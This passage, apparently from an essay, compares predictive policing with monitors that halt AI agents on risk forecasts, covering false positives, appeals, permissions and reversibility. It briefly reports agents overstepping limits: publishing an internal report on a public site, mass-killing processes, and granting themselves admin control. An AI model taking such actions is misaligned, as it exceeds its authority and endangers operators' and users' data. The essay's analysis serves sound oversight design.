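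According to a European Commission review, the ban has applied since February 2, 2025, with enforcement rules following on August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the European Union amended the Act, adding bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendment left the wording of point (d) unchanged. Police systems that fall outside the ban because they use more than a profile are classed as high-risk, but the amendment postponed the duties for such systems until December 2, 2027.

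None of this protects agents, because the ban covers only predictions about natural persons. Companies are normally outside it too. It also rarely covers an operator who scores users to protect its own business, unless the operator is doing police work or has a legal duty to predict crimes. The principle is still a useful test for flags, and the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* contain examples to compare them with.

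| Basis of the flag | Example | Nearest example for people |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's acts in this run | It has read customer records and plans to email them | Suspicious behavior in a crowd: allowed if a person reviews it before anyone acts |
| The type of task | It is doing communication work | Crime rate of an area: outside the ban unless it becomes part of a person's profile |
| The user | The account is registered in a certain country | Nationality: banned as the sole basis |
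| Other runs of the same model | Another copy leaked data last week | A child's score that rises because of a sibling or friend: probably banned |

A flag passes the test if it is based on the agent's own acts, but not if it is based only on the type of task. SafetyDrift's flags seem to depend mostly on task category. A task has no right to individual treatment, though, so the objection here is about accuracy. A flag based on task type cannot distinguish a harmful email run from a harmless one, and it repeatedly delays users who do only that kind of work.

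Flagging a run because of the user's country or language means judging a person by group, so the objection applies even where the law doesn't. The user's instructions during the run are conduct, so a monitor can fairly take them into account, for example when the user told the agent to ignore the company's privacy rules.

### What one copy of a model shows about another

Agents differ most from people in the last row of the table. Unlike human siblings, two copies of a model have the same weights, and given the same context and settings, they have the same chance of taking each next step. A risk estimated by replaying a stopped run therefore describes that run itself rather than an average over different individuals.

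One copy's behavior can also reveal a flaw that all the copies share. Suppose that one in ten new versions of a model has a flaw that makes it leak data in half its runs of a certain task, and that the other versions leak in one run in 1,000. Before its first run, a new version's risk of leaking on that task is about 5%. If that run ends in a leak, the chance that the version has the flaw rises to 98%, and the risk for every other copy on that task rises to 49%. One person's crime could hardly justify raising the forecast for a neighbor that much. The operator would have good reason to pause every copy doing that task, as a carmaker recalls a model after finding a faulty brake.

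The inference weakens as the copies' situations differ more. Dhodapkar and Pishori's small comparison of two Claude models suggested that the task matters more than the model, so another model's record on this task may be more informative than this model's record on a different one. Chance also weakens the inference, since half the copies in the example would not leak. Once the operator knows about the flaw, fixing or withdrawing the version is better than forecasting which of its runs will go wrong.

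### Whose harmless work gets stopped

Forecasting systems can also make more mistakes about some people than about others. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a critique of algorithms that make decisions about people by predicting their future, gives the example of the Public Safety Assessment, which informs pretrial detention in parts of the United States. The assessment draws on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so its risk thresholds lead courts there to detain too many people.

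Dhodapkar and Pishori expect the same problem with agents, and warn that a monitor tuned for communication tasks would flag too much system administration. A security tester's work, for example, may resemble an attack every day. At the error rates of Abbasi and colleagues' classifier, the tester would get about 39 false flags in 100 harmless runs, and a colleague with ordinary work would get about 12. If 5% of an operator's runs were like the tester's, the overall false positive rate would be 13.1%, so an operator who looked only at the average would hardly notice the problem.

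Language could have a similar effect. Some probes for malicious intent depend heavily on particular words, and such a monitor may misclassify both security work and text in languages that were rare in its training data. An operator can check for this by translating a sample of harmless runs, scoring both versions in shadow mode and comparing how often the monitor flags each.

A monitor that errs more often on some kinds of work is easier to correct than one that errs more often on some groups of people. Few would object to a separate threshold for security testing, but setting thresholds by nationality would be a new form of unequal treatment. Users can also exempt specific work, because Claude Code applies their permission rules before its classifier. A security team can allow one scanning tool without review, but the classifier would then no longer catch a hijacked agent that misused the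 scanner. Anthropic disregards rules so broad that they would allow any code to run.

Exempting the languages in which the monitor makes the most errors would be a poor remedy, since it would leave some users less protected. Until the monitor works equally well in every language, the operator can use a milder response in those languages, such as asking the user a question.

### Contesting a forecast

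People on a police list often have no practical way to challenge it. Four Pasco residents sued the sheriff in March 2021. A year later, the court dismissed their equal-protection claim and found no fundamental right "to be free from arrest", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. The other claims continued until December 2024, when the sheriff settled just before trial. He admitted that the visits had violated the families' rights under the First, Fourth and Fourteenth Amendments and promised never to resume the program. The settlement was for $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

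It took a lawsuit even to learn how the program worked. A Florida appeals court ruled that the sheriff's office had broken state law by refusing to release records about it. Southern Legal Counsel, which led the case, says the program began in 2011 and had operated with little public oversight.

A person on such a list also can't prove that they would not have committed a crime. Someone may find the errors only by examining many cases together. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes a Dutch investigation of OxRec, a tool that the probation service used about 44,000 times a year. The investigation found that OxRec had misjudged the risk of reoffending in a quarter of cases.

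An agent's user is in a better position, because the log shows what the agent did and replays can show what it would probably have done next. But on a hosted service, usually only the operator has the monitor's scores and can run the replays, so the user depends on the operator for three things.

First, the operator should promptly tell the user that the halt was based on a forecast and that the agent had not broken a rule. The notice should also list the saved work and any pending actions, such as queued emails.

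Second, the operator should give the user a reason for the halt that is specific enough to dispute. A label such as "Data Exfiltration" gives the user little to answer, whereas "The agent has read 400 customer records and its next planned step is an outside email" lets the user reply that the email will contain only totals. An attacker could use such details to learn how to avoid the monitor. The operator should therefore send them to the user without adding them to the agent's context, and may have to leave out the exact score and threshold.

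The third is an override, which should depend on who would be harmed if the forecast were right. A user who risks only their own files can reasonably decide to continue. If the agent might leak customers' data, someone responsible for that data should decide. Anthropic has built part of this distinction into Claude Code. A user can approve many blocked actions, but the classifier never approves sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organizations can add other actions to this category. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This extra step makes the choice deliberate, but a user who insists can still expose other people's data.

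Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that a proper appeals process cancels much of the efficiency gain that developers promise. They cite a Dutch algorithm that wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often because of incorrect data, and left them no recourse. Appeals against halting AI agents would also be expensive if the forecasts were imprecise. The operator in the earlier example has 100,000 runs and about 11,900 flags a day. If users appealed a fifth of the halts and each appeal took ten minutes to review, the operator would need about 50 full-time reviewers. Letting users decide whether a halted run should continue costs much less, but it protects less if they approve nearly everything.

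### Preventing harm without a forecast

The last objection is that forecasting displaces better kinds of prevention. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues studied eight systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and make a decision about that person, and found at least partial evidence of seven flaws in each. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. Their definition excludes PredPol because it forecasts places, and a monitor that halts agents because it does not predict what a person will do.

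Their main argument still applies, because it concerns the gap between a prediction and a good decision. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast, since the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. They found no real policy problem this simple. Higher bail, for example, can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. Halting an agent also has effects of its own, since it may leave a database half updated or lead the user to start again with fewer safeguards.

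In a thought experiment about what forecasting can displace, a US state replaces its minimum driving age with a limit on predicted accident risk. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers and 10% more teenage drivers. But families move to wealthier neighborhoods to improve their scores, parents can't plan for when a child will be able to drive, and teenagers who pass take more risks because they believe they are safe drivers. An age limit is cruder, but families know in advance what it requires.

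Permissions are the equivalent for agents. An operator could require approval for anything an agent sends outside the company after reading customer records. If fewer than about 12% of harmless runs do this, the rule would interrupt fewer of them than a monitor with SafetyDrift's false positive rate. Better still, the operator could give the agent a copy of the records with names and phone numbers removed. No run could then leak those details from the database, so the operator would not need to predict which one might.

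Making actions reversible also reduces the need for forecasts. The operator can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, move deleted files to a recycle bin and have the agent edit a copy of a database. Stopping the agent late then still prevents most of the harm, so the operator can wait for stronger evidence.

The objection that simple limits might make forecasts unnecessary is stronger for agents than for people. Police could prevent many burglaries by keeping everyone indoors at night, but that would be oppressive, which is one reason to look for a more selective method. An agent has no such freedom to lose and has only the access its operator gives it. An operator who wants to halt runs based on a forecast should therefore first show that the forecast prevents harm that simple limits would not, or prevents it with less disruption to users.

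Limiting what an agent can do also removes useful abilities, but how much it removes varies, as two actions that auto mode blocked at Anthropic show. In one, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A ban on public sharing would not have hindered that task. In the other, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. A cap on how much one command can stop would have prevented this, but it would also hinder a legitimate large cleanup.

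In the third case, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. This case is harder because the agent couldn't do the job without the power to grant roles. The operator could restrict the agent to a list of safe roles, but the next task might need one that isn't on the list.

Users also remove limits that slow them down, and a strict limit protects less than a looser one if users switch it off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and Gusto adopted auto mode because constant prompts were leading its engineers to bypass the checks too.

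Auto mode stopped all three actions when the agent proposed them, so none of these cases needed a forecast. Other harms are harder to stop with permissions or a last-minute check. An automatic shutoff would work for the household agent that leaves the stove on, but an operator can't build a shutoff for every combination of permitted actions. A forecast may be the only warning for the rest.
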